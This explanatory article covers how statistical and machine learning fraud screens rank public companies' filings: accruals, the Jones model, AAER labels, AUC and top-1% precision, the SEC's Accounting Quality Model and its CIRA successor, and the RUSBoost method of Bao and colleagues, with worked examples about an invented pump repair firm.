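# Machine learning fraud screens and the SEC's automated surveillance of company filings

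## What is a fraud screen, and what data does it read?

A fraud screen is a statistical model that ranks companies by how likely their published accounts are to contain misreporting. Its users include auditors, investors and the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which receives public companies' filings and enforces securities law. They have far too many companies to examine each one closely, so they run the model over every company's latest accounts and read those with the highest scores first. Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, call such a model a "first-pass screen".

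Older screens were short formulas that combined a few ratios, such as the eight that Messod Beneish tested in 1999. The F-score of Dechow and colleagues, which turns seven measures into a probability, was the academic standard before machine learning, according to Walker's *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (2021). The newer screens are the SEC's Accounting Quality Model, announced in 2012, and its successors, along with machine learning models that academics train on raw accounting numbers or the text of filings.

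The design of a fraud screen doesn't require that people run the companies on the list. A screen might also be able to monitor firms in which AI systems make most operating decisions, and detect when they drift from what their owners and the law intend. Whether it could depends largely on what screens read and how they learn, and both are easiest to see in a single annual report.

### From the ledger to the SEC

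Halden Pump Services, an invented company, repairs industrial pumps. Its bookkeepers enter every job, wage payment and purchase in a ledger. At the end of the year, its accountants add up the entries to produce financial statements, an outside auditor checks them, and Halden files them with the SEC in an annual report, Form 10-K. The SEC posts the report on EDGAR, its public filing system. The ledger stays at Halden, so an outside reader sees totals, such as a single figure for everything customers owe, but not the invoices behind them.

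The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) explains the main statements:

- The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on one date. The difference is the shareholders' equity.
- The income statement covers a period. It starts with revenue and deducts costs until it reaches profit.
- The cash flow statement tracks money in and out over the same period. Its first part usually reconciles profit with the cash that operations brought in or used up.

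The reconciliation of profit to cash is valuable to a screen because it shows how much of the profit the company received in cash. The financial statements are also accompanied by a lot of text. Footnotes explain the accounting policies that require management's hardest judgments, and a section called Management's Discussion and Analysis gives the managers' own account of the year.

Software can't interpret a figure such as "50,000" without a label showing what it measures. XBRL, a tagging format that the SEC introduced in stages starting in 2009, attaches such a label to each figure. According to the SEC's *Inline XBRL* page, a reader can click on a tagged figure to see its definition, its reporting period and the relevant accounting guidance. Companies used to prepare one document for people and a separate tagged copy for machines, but in 2018 the SEC adopted rules that combine the two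 in a single document. In a 10-K, companies must tag the cover page, the financial statements with their footnotes and schedules, and information about the auditor. They don't have to tag management's narrative, so software has to process it as ordinary prose.

Tags make screening fast. *The SEC's Renewed Focus on Accounting Fraud* (Boyle, Boyle and Carpenter, 2014) quotes an account that the SEC's model could process a filing on the day it came in and have a report on the company ready within 24 hours of the filing's posting on EDGAR. Academic models mostly use numbers from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts that goes back decades before the first tags.

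### Profit without cash

Suppose Halden has billed $900,000 for the year, all of it paid, and has spent $800,000 in cash on wages and parts. In the last week of December its engineers finish one more job, for $50,000, and the customer has sixty days to pay. The engineers' wages are already in the $800,000. Accounting rules put revenue in the period in which the company earns it, so the job counts this year. Leaving tax aside, the accounts change like this:

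| | Without the December job | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $900,000 | $950,000 |
| Costs, all paid in cash | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Profit | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Cash received minus cash paid | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Customers' unpaid bills at year-end | $0 | $50,000 |

Profit has risen by half, but the bank balance has not changed. The $50,000 gap is an accrual, a part of reported profit that the company has not yet received or paid in cash. Nothing about it is suspicious. When the customer pays in February, the accrual reverses, and next year's cash flow exceeds next year's profit by $50,000.

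Halden's managers have to judge how much of the bill the customer will pay. If they expect to lose a tenth of it, they set aside $5,000 and report a profit of $145,000. If they expect to lose a fiftieth, they set aside $1,000 and report $149,000. Either could be an honest estimate. Accountants use the term discretionary accruals for the part of accruals that depends on management's judgment. Boyle and colleagues give other examples, such as the expected cost of warranty repairs and the revenue to recognise on a half-finished construction project.

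Managers who choose $1,000 because it gets them to a profit target are practising earnings management, which means using accounting choices to make profit look the way they want. Much of it is lawful. *Earnings Management* reports that the accounting scholars Patricia Dechow and Douglas Skinner see an intent to distort the picture in both fraud and ordinary earnings management, but only fraud breaks generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP, the US rulebook). If Halden's December customer does not exist, that is fraud. Many cases are harder to classify. In 1998 Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, complained of companies operating in "the gray area between legitimacy and outright fraud".

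A screen has trouble telling the honest job, the convenient estimate and the invented customer apart because all three raise the year's profit and unpaid bills while leaving cash flat. Accruals are still informative. In the data of Dechow and colleagues, a broad measure of accruals averaged 12.6% of assets in years that companies misstated, against 3.2% across all companies. But accruals were about as high in the years *before* the misstatement. One explanation is that managers first use up the discretion the rules allow and break the rules later. The pension figures fit this explanation, since misstating companies assumed an 8.2% return on their pension funds where others assumed 7.3%, and a higher assumption lowers the reported pension expense. The other explanation is that an optimistic company extends credit and builds up inventory for growth that never comes, and only then do its managers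 start to cheat. Both explanations can be true of the same company.

Some misreporting also brings in real cash. The researchers expected misstating companies to inflate credit sales, and were surprised that cash sales also grew unusually fast. They note that these companies were often expanding, and that many had arranged real transactions to make their results look better, such as selling to related parties or forcing goods onto customers at the end of a quarter. A screen that measured only the gap between profit and cash could miss such transactions.

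### Learning from past cases

A machine learning screen is built from past examples rather than from a theory of which accruals look bad. Nearly all of these models use supervised learning, in which a researcher gives an algorithm many examples, each labeled with the right answer. The algorithm adjusts a formula until the examples with one answer tend to score higher than those with the other, and the researcher then applies the formula to new cases. Each example is a firm-year, which is one company's accounts for one year. The public dataset of Bao, Ke and colleagues, who built the best-known of these models, has a row for each firm-year and columns for 28 raw items such as total assets, inventories, receivables and the share price. Another column holds the label, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for everything else.

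The labels come from Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases (AAERs), which the SEC has published since 1982, during or at the end of its investigations into accounting misconduct. Turning them into labels takes work, because AAERs are legal notices and many involve no misstated accounts. The SEC's *Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases* page for 2014 lists eight releases dated December 8, all of which name an accounting firm. The list is incomplete, according to the SEC. Dechow and colleagues read 2,190 releases, which covered 896 companies. They excluded 220 companies because the case concerned something else, such as bribery, or because they could not tie the misstatement to particular periods. Of the remaining 676 companies, 451 had misstated at least one full year's accounts. Revenue was the most common problem, in 54% of the 676. By the end of 2021, the dataset that grew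 out of this work held 4,278 releases and 1,087 cases involving a company's quarterly or annual statements, according to its *AAER Dataset Description*.

Known misstatements are a very small share of the accounts that public companies file. Dechow and colleagues had 494 misstated firm-years among 133,461, or 0.37%. Walker counted 964 among 146,045 in Bao and colleagues' data, or about 0.7%. Those 964 came from only 413 separate cases, because a fraud often runs for several years.

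Fraud is surely more common than this. The SEC has a limited budget and picks cases with strong evidence, often after the company has corrected its accounts or an insider or journalist has reported a problem. Years can pass between a filing and the AAER about it. A 1 in the data therefore means that the company misstated its accounts and the SEC acted, while a 0 covers both honest companies and those that nobody caught, which skews what the models learn. New labels have also become scarcer. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counts just 10 accounting and auditing actions begun in 2025, down 68% from the year before and the fewest in nine years.

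### Grading a ranked list

Fraud labels are so rare that a model that classifies every company as honest is right more than 99% of the time. Accuracy is therefore useless as a measure of success, so researchers evaluate how well the model ranks companies instead, mostly in two ways.

Imagine ten companies, two of them frauds, and two screens that rank them from most to least suspicious:

| Rank | Screen X | Screen Y |
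| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | honest | honest |
| 2 | **fraud** | honest |
| 3 | honest | **fraud** |
| 4 | honest | **fraud** |
| 5 | **fraud** | honest |
| 6 to 10 | honest | honest |

The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a screen ranks a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen honest company. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With two frauds and eight honest companies, there are sixteen possible pairs of one fraud and one honest company. If Screen X ranks one fraud above seven honest companies and the other above five, it gets twelve pairs right, so its AUC is 12/16, or 0.75. If Screen Y ranks each fraud above six honest companies, it also gets twelve pairs right and has the same AUC.

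Now suppose the investigators have time to check only two companies. One of screen X's top two is a fraud, while neither of screen Y's is. Precision at the top, the share of the highest-ranked companies that turn out to be real cases, is 50% for X and zero for Y. AUC, by contrast, measures how well a screen orders the whole list, including companies too far down for the investigators to check.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (2020) argues for judging screens by the companies at the top of the list, because regulators cannot investigate everything a model flags, and even the best model flags many more honest companies than fraudulent ones. A common cutoff is the top 1%, because AAERs typically cover less than 1% of companies in a year. The Bao dataset has about 6,000 companies a year, so the top 1% is about 60 companies. A random list of 60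 would contain less than half of one known fraud on average, so a screen can do several times better than chance and still be wrong about nearly every company it flags.

Boyle and colleagues quote Craig Lewis, then the SEC's chief economist, on how a model's wrong flags burden both the companies flagged and the staff who spend time looking into them.

### A score is not a case

A fraud screen can rate a company as high risk even when the estimated probability of misstatement is low. Dechow and colleagues calculated an F-score for Enron for 2000, the year before the company collapsed in an accounting scandal. Their formula gave Enron a 1.02% probability of misstatement, which was 2.76 times the average company's and above their "high risk" cutoff of 2.45. The screen succeeded in flagging Enron, which went on to be the subject of 24 AAERs, more than any other company in their data. The high-risk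 group contained 93 firm-years that the SEC had identified as misstated and 6,665 that it had not. These counts come from the same data that the researchers used to fit the formula, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it would be on new data.

No court would accept odds like that as evidence of fraud, and the SEC does not offer them as such. Scott Bauguess, in *Has Big Data Made Us Lazy?*, a speech he gave in 2016 as the SEC's deputy chief economist, told an audience of accounting academics that the agency's models "can tell us only where to focus our attention". To bring a securities fraud case in federal court, he explained, SEC staff have to establish:

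- manipulation or deception, through a false statement or an omission
- materiality, meaning roughly that the matter was important enough to count with investors
- a connection to the purchase or sale of securities
- intent, or knowledge of wrongdoing

The 28 columns contain little of this. An unusual receivables figure could come from an invented customer, a bad estimate or strong December sales, and telling them apart takes invoices, emails and testimony. Even the AAERs used as labels often contain no admission, because companies and managers typically settle without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations. That is why Dechow and colleagues write "misstatement" where others write "fraud".

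Machine learning can make it harder to build a case from a score. With a short formula, an analyst can at least see which ratio drove the result. Bauguess warned that many machine learning methods do not generally point to a particular act that might be a violation, so an investigator looking into a high-scoring company may have to start without an allegation to check.

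## How did the SEC's Accounting Quality Model work, and what became of it?

The SEC based its own fraud screen, the Accounting Quality Model (AQM), on a theory of accruals rather than on a set of labeled cases. The AQM was a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others, and it predicted the size of a company's accruals. SEC staff would then look first at the companies whose accruals seemed to contain the most management judgment.

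Craig Lewis gave the fullest public account of the design of the Accounting Quality Model (AQM) in *Risk Modeling at the SEC* (Lewis, 2012), a speech to financial executives that December, when the model was still unfinished. His economists had already built a model that used performance data to pick out hedge fund advisers for review, and he wanted the AQM to do something similar for company accounts.

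### Predicting normal accruals

An outsider can work out a company's total accruals from its filings, but the filings don't show how much of that total is discretionary. The accounting scholar Jennifer Jones proposed a way to estimate the discretionary part in 1991, in a study of US companies that wanted protection from imports and so had a reason to look less profitable than they were. Her method predicts the accruals a company would normally have, given its growth and equipment, and treats the difference from the actual total as discretionary.

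For one company in one year, the Jones regression is:

TA / A = α × (1 / A) + β₁ × (ΔREV / A) + β₂ × (PPE / A) + ε

- TA is total accruals.
- A is the company's total assets at the end of the previous year.
- ΔREV is the change in revenue since the previous year.
- PPE is property, plant and equipment, the company's fixed assets.
- α, β₁ and β₂ are the weights that the regression estimates.
- ε is the residual, the part of accruals that the other terms fail to predict.

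The formula includes revenue because a growing company usually has more unpaid customer bills and more inventory, so β₁ tends to be positive. It includes fixed assets because depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and machines, lowers profit without using cash that year, so β₂ tends to be negative. Dividing everything by assets makes large and small companies comparable. The formula uses last year's assets because this year's include any accruals managers have inflated.

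Jones estimated the weights from each company's own earlier years. Later researchers mostly estimate them from other companies in the same industry and year, so the method compares a company with its peers.

Halden Pump Services, the invented repair company, can serve as an illustration again, some years on and with new invented numbers. It starts the year with $1,000,000 in assets and has $400,000 of workshops and machinery. Its revenue grows by $200,000. It reports a profit of $190,000, while its operations bring in $100,000 in cash, so total accruals are $90,000, or 0.09 of opening assets. Suppose a regression on other repair companies gives α = $10,000, β₁ = 0.15 and β₂ = −0.05. Halden's predicted accruals, as a share of opening assets, are then:

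0.01 + (0.15 × 0.20) − (0.05 × 0.40) = 0.02

That is $20,000. The residual is 0.07, so the Jones method puts Halden's discretionary accruals at $70,000.

However, a residual contains everything the formula leaves out. If Halden won a hospital contract this year and hospitals pay slowly, the $70,000 includes the extra unpaid bills as well as any that its managers made up.

Invented sales cause a second problem because they increase revenue growth, which raises the accruals that the formula treats as normal. The modified Jones model, a common variant, addresses this by subtracting the rise in customers' unpaid bills from revenue growth. If $80,000 of Halden's new revenue is still unpaid, only $120,000 of growth counts, so predicted accruals fall to $8,000 and the discretionary estimate rises to $82,000. However, the variant treats every increase in credit sales as suspect, including the hospital's.

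Lewis knew about such weaknesses. Academics, he told his audience, often found that the standard models failed to identify earnings management reliably.

### Putting the warning signs into the regression

Lewis's change was to stop treating discretion as a leftover. The AQM would include factors associated with discretionary accruals in the regression itself, next to the factors that explain normal ones. He described this only in words, but the equation would look something like this:

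TA / A = normal factors + risk indicators + risk inducers + ε

Each group represents a weighted sum of several measures. The model estimates discretionary accruals from the two risk groups, and the SEC would use that estimate to find the companies that seemed to be managing their earnings most aggressively.

Risk indicators are traits that go directly with earnings management. Lewis gave three examples:

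- **High book profit beside low taxable income.** A company reports one profit to shareholders and calculates another for the tax authorities, under different rules. One that chooses policies to make the first large and the second small may be using its discretion in both places.
- **Many off-balance-sheet transactions.** These keep assets or debts out of the company's main accounts. Lewis said that most companies use them legitimately, but that many of the largest accounting scandals had used them to hide poor results.
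- **Friction with the auditor.** An outsider can't observe an argument between a company and its auditor, so the model would use changes of auditor and late financial statements as signs of one.

Risk inducers are circumstances that give managers a motive to misreport. A company might be losing market share, for example, or earning less than its competitors. If its managers think the trouble is temporary, they may be tempted to hide it by reporting profit that belongs to future years. This part of the model relies on a theory of why human managers misreport, which might not apply to a firm run by AI systems. Someone would first have to work out what leads such a firm to misreport.

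Suppose Halden shows three of these warning signs. The weights are again invented. In a real regression, adding new factors would change the weights on growth and fixed assets, but here they stay the same to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Halden's figure | Weight | Contribution to predicted accruals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal factors | as before | as before | 0.02 |
| Book profit above taxable income (indicator) | 0.06 of assets more than peers | 0.5 | 0.03 |
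| Change of auditor (indicator) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Lost market share (inducer) | 2 percentage points | 0.005 per point | 0.01 |
| Predicted accruals | | | 0.07 |
| Actual accruals | | | 0.09 |
| Residual | | | 0.02 |

The three warning signs add up to 0.05, so the AQM estimate of Halden's discretionary accruals would be $50,000 instead of $70,000. The remaining $20,000 is unexplained and does not have to be attributed to the managers.

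A rival with the same growth, fixed assets and accruals as Halden, but none of the warning signs, would also have $70,000 of discretionary accruals under the Jones method but none under the AQM. The AQM's result is more accurate if the rival's customers simply pay late, but it misses the fraud if managers invented a customer without changing auditors or losing market share.

A company could have all of Halden's warning signs but accruals of exactly $20,000, the amount the Jones formula predicts. Its Jones residual would be zero, but its warning signs would still add up to $50,000. If the SEC used only the part predicted from the warning signs, the model would flag this company for resembling others with high accruals, even though its own are normal. Lewis said only that the SEC calculated discretionary accruals "from the model estimates", so it is unclear whether the SEC added the residual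 back in.

The design does give an investigator a starting point. Ostiller and Stark (2015) report in *The SEC's Renewed Focus on Accounting Fraud* that the AQM's output included a risk score and the factors that made the company an outlier. For Halden, more than half the estimate comes from the gap between book and taxable profit, so a reviewer would probably read the tax footnote first.

### Choosing the factors and the peers

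Someone has to decide which factors count as normal and which as discretionary, because the choice can't be made from the regression. Suppose an accountant points out that repair companies get generous tax deductions for new machinery, so a large gap between book and taxable profit is ordinary in the trade. The SEC could then move the gap into the normal group. The predicted accruals would stay at 0.07 and the regression would fit the data equally well, but Halden's discretionary accruals would drop from $50,000 to $20,000.

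Lewis wanted both the accounting literature and the experience of SEC staff to guide these decisions. As his economists built the model, they asked its future users for feedback. They also made it easy to add and remove factors, so that each part of the agency could have a version suited to its work.

The other big choice is the comparison group. *SEC Chief Economist Describes Risk Assessment Initiative* (2012) reports that Lewis thought any such analysis should show how a company compares with others in the same business and, given what the SEC knows about all registrants, which ones are outliers in their line of business. Following the same approach, the AQM would use filings from all registrants, allow for differences between industries, and compare each company with its peers at the time. If a recession made every repair company's customers pay late, Halden's late payers would not stand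 out, and neither would a bad practice that the whole industry had adopted.

### What Lewis did and didn't claim

Lewis warned that a poorly designed model could produce many false positives, wrongly identifying companies as outliers. He also cautioned that a real outlier may be practising lawful earnings management.

How much the second problem matters depends on who uses the list. The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance reviews filings and asks companies to improve their disclosures, so a company with aggressive but lawful accounting is useful for its reviewers to find. The Division of Enforcement, which brings cases, would probably have no case to bring against the same company. The same ranked list could therefore have a good hit rate for Corporation Finance and a poor one for Enforcement. According to Ostiller and Stark, the SEC initially designed the AQM mainly for Corporation Finance.

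Lewis said that examiners could also consult the scores before an examination, and that staff who handle tips could use them to judge a tipster's allegations. He described the model as one more tool for staff who already had several, and said "Far from it" of the idea that it could "detect fraud".

The speech leaves out most of what an outsider would need to test the model. Lewis said he couldn't "give away the store", and he offered examples of factors but no full list or weights. Researchers commonly test accounting models by checking how well they predict AAERs, the SEC's published accounting cases. Lewis said his economists had replicated this work while developing the AQM, but he didn't say how well their own model did.

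SEC officials named more of the model's measures in later speeches and interviews, but the SEC does not appear to have ever published the weights or the share of flagged companies that turned out to have misreported. The AQM has no published test results to compare with those of the academic models in the following sections.

### RoboCop was a prototype

The press called the model RoboCop, and lawyers began to prepare their clients for it. Garcia, Ferrillo and Jacques (2013), in *"Robocop" on the Beat*, told company directors that a high score might bring a letter from Corporation Finance with questions about problem areas. In worse cases it could lead to an informal inquiry by Enforcement, or to a formal investigation. They advised companies to get their XBRL tags right, because the AQM probably couldn't recognise an innocent coding mistake, and warned that a change of auditor could draw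 attention.

This was reasonable advice about a tool that the SEC was promoting. Andrew Ceresney, the agency's enforcement director, had called the AQM "recently developed technology" in a September 2013 speech. But in June 2014 he admitted that the model was still a prototype, according to Perkins Coie's *Danger, Will Robinson?* (2014). Lewis had left the SEC the month before.

The SEC continued development in its Division of Economic and Risk Analysis (DERA), the new name for the division Lewis had led. When DERA gained an Office of Risk Assessment, Private Banker International reported that the division was still developing a tool to find reporting irregularities and "help assess corporate issuer risk". DERA was working on it with Enforcement's accounting task force and Corporation Finance. The description fits the program the SEC announced next.

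The RoboCop image also exaggerated how much the system relied on tagged filings. Garcia and colleagues wrote that XBRL had made the AQM possible, and Ostiller and Stark wrote that the tags let it compare companies. The claim that the model could process a filing on the day it arrived gave the same impression. But Mark Flannery, who succeeded Lewis as chief economist, said in an interview for FEI Daily's *DERA, CIRA, and XBRL at the SEC* (2015) that the data in the AQM's successor came mainly from commercial databases. He said it also used some XBRL figures, and he expected to use more as the tagged record grew longer.

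That doesn't rule out a fast prototype that ran on tags, but it suggests that the finished tool didn't normally screen filings the same day. Commercial databases also left a gap in coverage. Flannery said that they had less information on small companies, and that the tagged data had increased the number of companies with usable financial statements by about a third.

### From one score to 230 measures

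The Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment program (CIRA), which Flannery presented in February 2015, succeeded the AQM. FEI Daily quotes him calling it "the Accounting Quality Model on steroids". The AQM had concentrated on accruals. CIRA kept the accruals measures and added many others, and had about 100 measures in all at the time of the interview. By October 2016 it had more than 230, according to Bauguess.

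Flannery and Bauguess between them mentioned:

- growth, earnings and shareholder returns compared with peers
- standard ratios, such as profit relative to assets or to equity
- earnings smoothing, which means using accounting choices to even out good and bad years
- tax treatments and auditor activity
- information about the board and indicators of managers' actions

Flannery aimed to include more or less anything an accounting textbook would recommend for evaluating a company. Ostiller and Stark give the example of inventory that grows faster than sales. Goods that pile up unsold may have lost value, and a company that doesn't record the loss is overstating its profit.

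SEC staff use these measures through dashboards. In *Directors Forum 2016 Keynote Address*, Ceresney (2016) said the dashboards let staff compare a company with its peers, focus on a particular kind of anomaly, or list all companies that meet certain criteria. Staff can also set and adjust the cutoffs and look more closely at particular corporate events.

In the Halden example, an accountant in Enforcement who had received a tip about the company could open its page and see how its unpaid bills, tax gap and profit compared with those of other repair companies. A colleague with no particular company in mind could search for every company whose inventory grew at least twice as fast as its sales in a year when it also changed auditors. If the search returned 300 companies, the colleague could raise the cutoff to three times.

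The AQM that Lewis described used a regression to weight the factors and combine them into an estimate for each company. On the CIRA dashboard, the user instead decides which measures to combine and how extreme a value has to be to count. The dashboard still included the accruals model, but as one group of measures among many.

The change gave investigators more freedom and made the system harder to evaluate. A researcher can calculate the AUC of a single ranking, or its precision at the top. CIRA has no single hit rate because it can produce a separate list for each combination of measures and cutoffs, and a disappointing list may be due more to the user's choice of criteria than to the data.

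### Why the tools cannot work on their own

Flannery disliked the RoboCop name because it suggested that a machine was making the decisions. Bauguess quotes him as saying that DERA's tools "do not – indeed cannot – work on their own". Simple arithmetic supports this claim, though officials at an enforcement agency might well make it whatever their software could do.

Suppose a dashboard marked the most extreme 1% of companies on each of 230 independent measures. An ordinary company would have a 90% chance of at least one mark, and would get more than two on average. Real measures overlap heavily, since a company with unusual profit relative to assets tends to have unusual profit relative to equity as well, so the true chance would be lower. Still, with this many measures, a lot of honest companies will be outliers on at least one. Flannery said in the FEI Daily interview that expert staff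 don't know whether an apparent anomaly comes from an actual problem until they have looked at the company's overall situation.

Bauguess also argued that classical statistics, which CIRA used, requires human knowledge at the start. Someone has to translate what experienced investigators know about what misconduct tends to look like into quantities that a computer can calculate from a filing. With machine learning, which the SEC was by then applying to the text of filings, more of the work comes at the end, when someone has to interpret what the algorithm has found.

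He also described a use in which false alarms do much less damage. The SEC receives many tips, complaints and referrals, often about a company that one of its risk programs already covers. An investigator can then check at once whether the figures fit the allegation. If a former employee writes that Halden is billing customers who don't exist, and Halden's unpaid customer bills are far above those of its peers, the tip deserves attention sooner. Without those figures the tip might have waited in a queue, and they would not have justified an investigation on their own. The tip also gives investigators a specific act to look into, which a score usually doesn't.

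### The trail after 2017

Public mentions of CIRA become rare after these speeches. The latest one by name seems to be in *Increased Use of Big Data in SEC Enforcement*, a June 2017 article by the law firm Willkie. It credits CIRA and other technology with helping the SEC start more investigations itself, where it had once relied heavily on whistleblowers and referrals. The SEC does not seem to have publicly announced that it retired or replaced the program.

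The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) lists three applications that the agency developed for its own staff, and CIRA is not one of them:

- **Filer Profile** brings together a company's financial and audit-related data and highlights points that may be high-risk.
- **Financial Statement Query Viewer** compares tagged figures and text across filings and periods, and can track how a company changes its footnotes.
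- **iView** charts figures over time, compares them with benchmarks and finds disclosures for which a company made up its own tags.

CIRA's absence from the list is weak evidence that the SEC has dropped it, because the list covers applications for machine-readable filings, and in 2015 CIRA still ran mostly on commercial data. DERA is still large, with about 170 people according to *How DERA Helps with Rulemaking (and More)* (2026), so it could be maintaining the program, or a descendant under another name, without saying so. Of the three listed tools, Filer Profile sounds the most like CIRA, since it also directs staff to the parts of a company's accounts that look risky, though its description doesn't mention discretionary accruals.

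## How does machine learning find fraud in raw accounting numbers?

The SEC's economists started from a theory of accruals and chose the warning signs themselves. In *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms Using a Machine Learning Approach* (2020), Bao, Ke and colleagues left more of that work to an algorithm. They gave it 28 figures from each company's accounts and used it to find which combinations were associated with fraud.

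Most accounting research on fraud tries to explain what causes it. Bao and colleagues wanted only to minimize prediction errors on companies outside the algorithm's training data. These goals can conflict. A formula that includes every real cause has many weights, and estimates of those weights from a few hundred frauds will be unreliable, so a simpler formula may predict better.

Four of the five researchers presented an early version at a machine learning conference in November 2015. That version, *Detecting Accounting Frauds in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2016), already used raw accounting figures and reported much better "balanced accuracy" than earlier models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of frauds that a model flags and the share of honest companies that it clears.

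Balanced accuracy can make a screen look more useful than it is. *Detecting Accounting Frauds in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms* (Bao, Ke and colleagues, 2015), a longer draft from the same autumn, shows this with the best earlier model. That model had flagged 80% of frauds and cleared 90.6% of non-frauds, for a balanced accuracy of about 85%. But only 118 of the 17,716 firm-years from 2003 to 2005 were known frauds. At the same rates, the model would flag about 94 of those frauds, along with 1,654 firm-years with no known fraud. The researchers therefore switched to AUC and to measures of how well a model does in the 1% of firm-years it ranks as most suspicious.

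### Raw items or ratios?

These are the 28 items, as Bao and colleagues list them in the notes to their public dataset:

| Source | Items |
| --- | --- |
| Balance sheet, assets (8) | cash and short-term investments; short-term investments alone; receivables; inventories; current assets; property, plant and equipment; other investments; total assets |
| Balance sheet, debts and equity (9) | accounts payable; debt due within a year; income taxes payable; current liabilities; long-term debt; total liabilities; common equity; preferred stock; retained earnings |
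| Income statement (7) | sales; cost of goods sold; depreciation and amortization; interest expense; income taxes; income before extraordinary items; net income |
| Cash flow statement (2) | long-term debt issued; stock sold |
| Stock market (2) | shares outstanding; year-end share price |

Earlier models mostly used ratios that experts had designed, such as the change in receivables divided by average assets. The argument for raw items is that experts may have designed the wrong ratios, or too few, and an algorithm can't find patterns that its ratios leave out. The researchers point out in their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog that theories about fraud are probably incomplete because people who commit it try to hide it.

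The choice of items still depended on theory, though. According to Bao and colleagues' draft, most of the list comes from 40 items that earlier fraud researchers had used to build their ratios. Bao and colleagues then dropped every item that was missing for more than a quarter of firm-years. This removed the estimate of how much customers will fail to pay, which is the figure that Halden's managers could adjust to reach a profit target. It also removed the assumed return on pension funds, which Dechow and colleagues had found to be higher at misstating companies.

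There is also a good argument for ratios. Jofre and Gerlach (2018), in *Fighting Accounting Fraud Through Forensic Data Analytics*, fed 20 of them to decision trees and boosting methods, reasoning that manipulation disturbs the normal relation between two accounts and that a ratio measures this relation directly. Decision trees capture the relation poorly from raw figures alone, because each test in an ordinary tree compares a single figure with a fixed cutoff. To find companies whose unpaid bills exceed 15% of sales, a tree has to test whether sales are above $1 million and then whether unpaid bills are above $150,000, and repeat this for sales of $2 million, $5 million and so on.

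The 28 items also lack information that the ratios contain. Each describes a single year, while many of the ratios measure a change from the year before. The items also leave out cash flow from operations. So nobody could calculate Halden's accruals from its row in the dataset, and the model lacks the quantity at the center of the Accounting Quality Model. But raw dollar amounts reveal a company's size, which most ratios remove. Knowing size may help prediction for a bad reason, if the SEC is more likely to pursue companies of a certain size.

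In the 2015 draft, Bao and colleagues tested the inputs separately from the algorithm by running the same kind of regression on 14 ratios and then on 24 raw items. When tested on the years 2003 to 2005, the AUC was 0.654 with ratios and 0.747 with raw items. But the share of known frauds among the top 1% of companies on the list barely rose, from 1.3% with ratios to 1.7% with raw items. The raw items were also not completely raw, because the researchers first rescaled each company's figures so that their squares added up to 1. This removes most of the effect of company size, much as dividing by total assets would.

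The raw-item approach is attractive for AI-run firms because it needs no theory of why human managers misreport, whereas the risk inducers in the Accounting Quality Model depend on one. But it needs hundreds of past cases to learn from, and nobody has a collection of cases in which authorities caught AI-run firms misreporting.

### One round of RUSBoost

Frauds are so rare that an ordinary algorithm tends to classify almost every company as honest. The textbook chapter *Prediction* demonstrates this with the same 28 items. Its training data had 67,174 firm-years up to 2001, and an analyst in September 2002 would have known of 209 frauds among them. A logistic regression gave only one firm-year, which was a fraud, a fraud probability above 50%, and missed the other 208 frauds.

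RUSBoost deals with the problem in two ways. "RUS" stands for random undersampling, which means training on only a few of the honest firm-years at a time. "Boost" refers to boosting, a method that builds many weak models in sequence, each concentrating on the mistakes of those before it. The procedure is:

1. Give every firm-year in the training data the same weight.
2. Keep the frauds and draw a random sample of the non-frauds, either as many as there are frauds or twice as many.
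3. Fit a small decision tree to this sample. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the share price is above $20, that ends in a verdict of fraud or not.
4. Apply the tree to all the training data and add up the weights of the firm-years it gets wrong. The result, as a share of the total weight, is the tree's weighted error.
5. Give the tree a vote that is larger the smaller its error.
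6. Raise the weights of the firm-years it got wrong relative to the others.
7. Go back to step 2 and repeat, often hundreds of times. Then add up the votes.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 firm-years, seven of them frauds. Each firm-year starts with a weight of 0.001. The algorithm fits a tree to the seven frauds and seven randomly chosen honest firm-years, then applies the tree to all 1,000. The tree misses two frauds and wrongly flags 298 honest firm-years, which is not surprising after training on so few examples. Each of these 300 mistakes has a weight of 0.001, so the tree's weighted error is 0.3.

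The tree's vote is half the natural logarithm of the weight it got right divided by the weight it got wrong:

vote = ½ × ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.42

The algorithm multiplies the weight of each mistake by e^0.42, or about 1.53, and the weight of each correct case by e^−0.42, or about 0.65. Each mistake therefore gains weight by a factor of 2.33 relative to a correct case, which is simply 0.7 divided by 0.3. After rescaling so that the weights add up to 1 again, they look like this:

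| | Firm-years | Weight of each before | Weight of each after | Total weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 700 | 0.001 | 0.00071 | 0.5 |
| Mistakes | 300 | 0.001 | 0.00167 | 0.5 |

The first tree's mistakes now carry exactly half the total weight, so a copy of that tree would have a weighted error of 0.5 and a vote of zero. The second tree gets a positive vote only if it correctly classifies some of the cases the first tree misclassified.

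The second round uses the same seven frauds and a new draw of seven honest firm-years, because any single draw leaves out almost all the honest firm-years. Over 300 rounds, each honest firm-year is drawn about twice on average, so the model learns from nearly all of them while each tree still trains on equal numbers of frauds and honest firm-years.

At the end, the model scores each company by adding a tree's vote if that tree classifies the company as a fraud and subtracting it if not. Suppose there are three trees with errors of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4, which give them votes of 0.42, 0.31 and 0.20. If the first and third classify Halden as a fraud and the second doesn't, Halden's score is about 0.3. A competitor that only the first tree flags scores about −0.1. The screen ranks Halden higher, so an investigator working down the list would reach it first.

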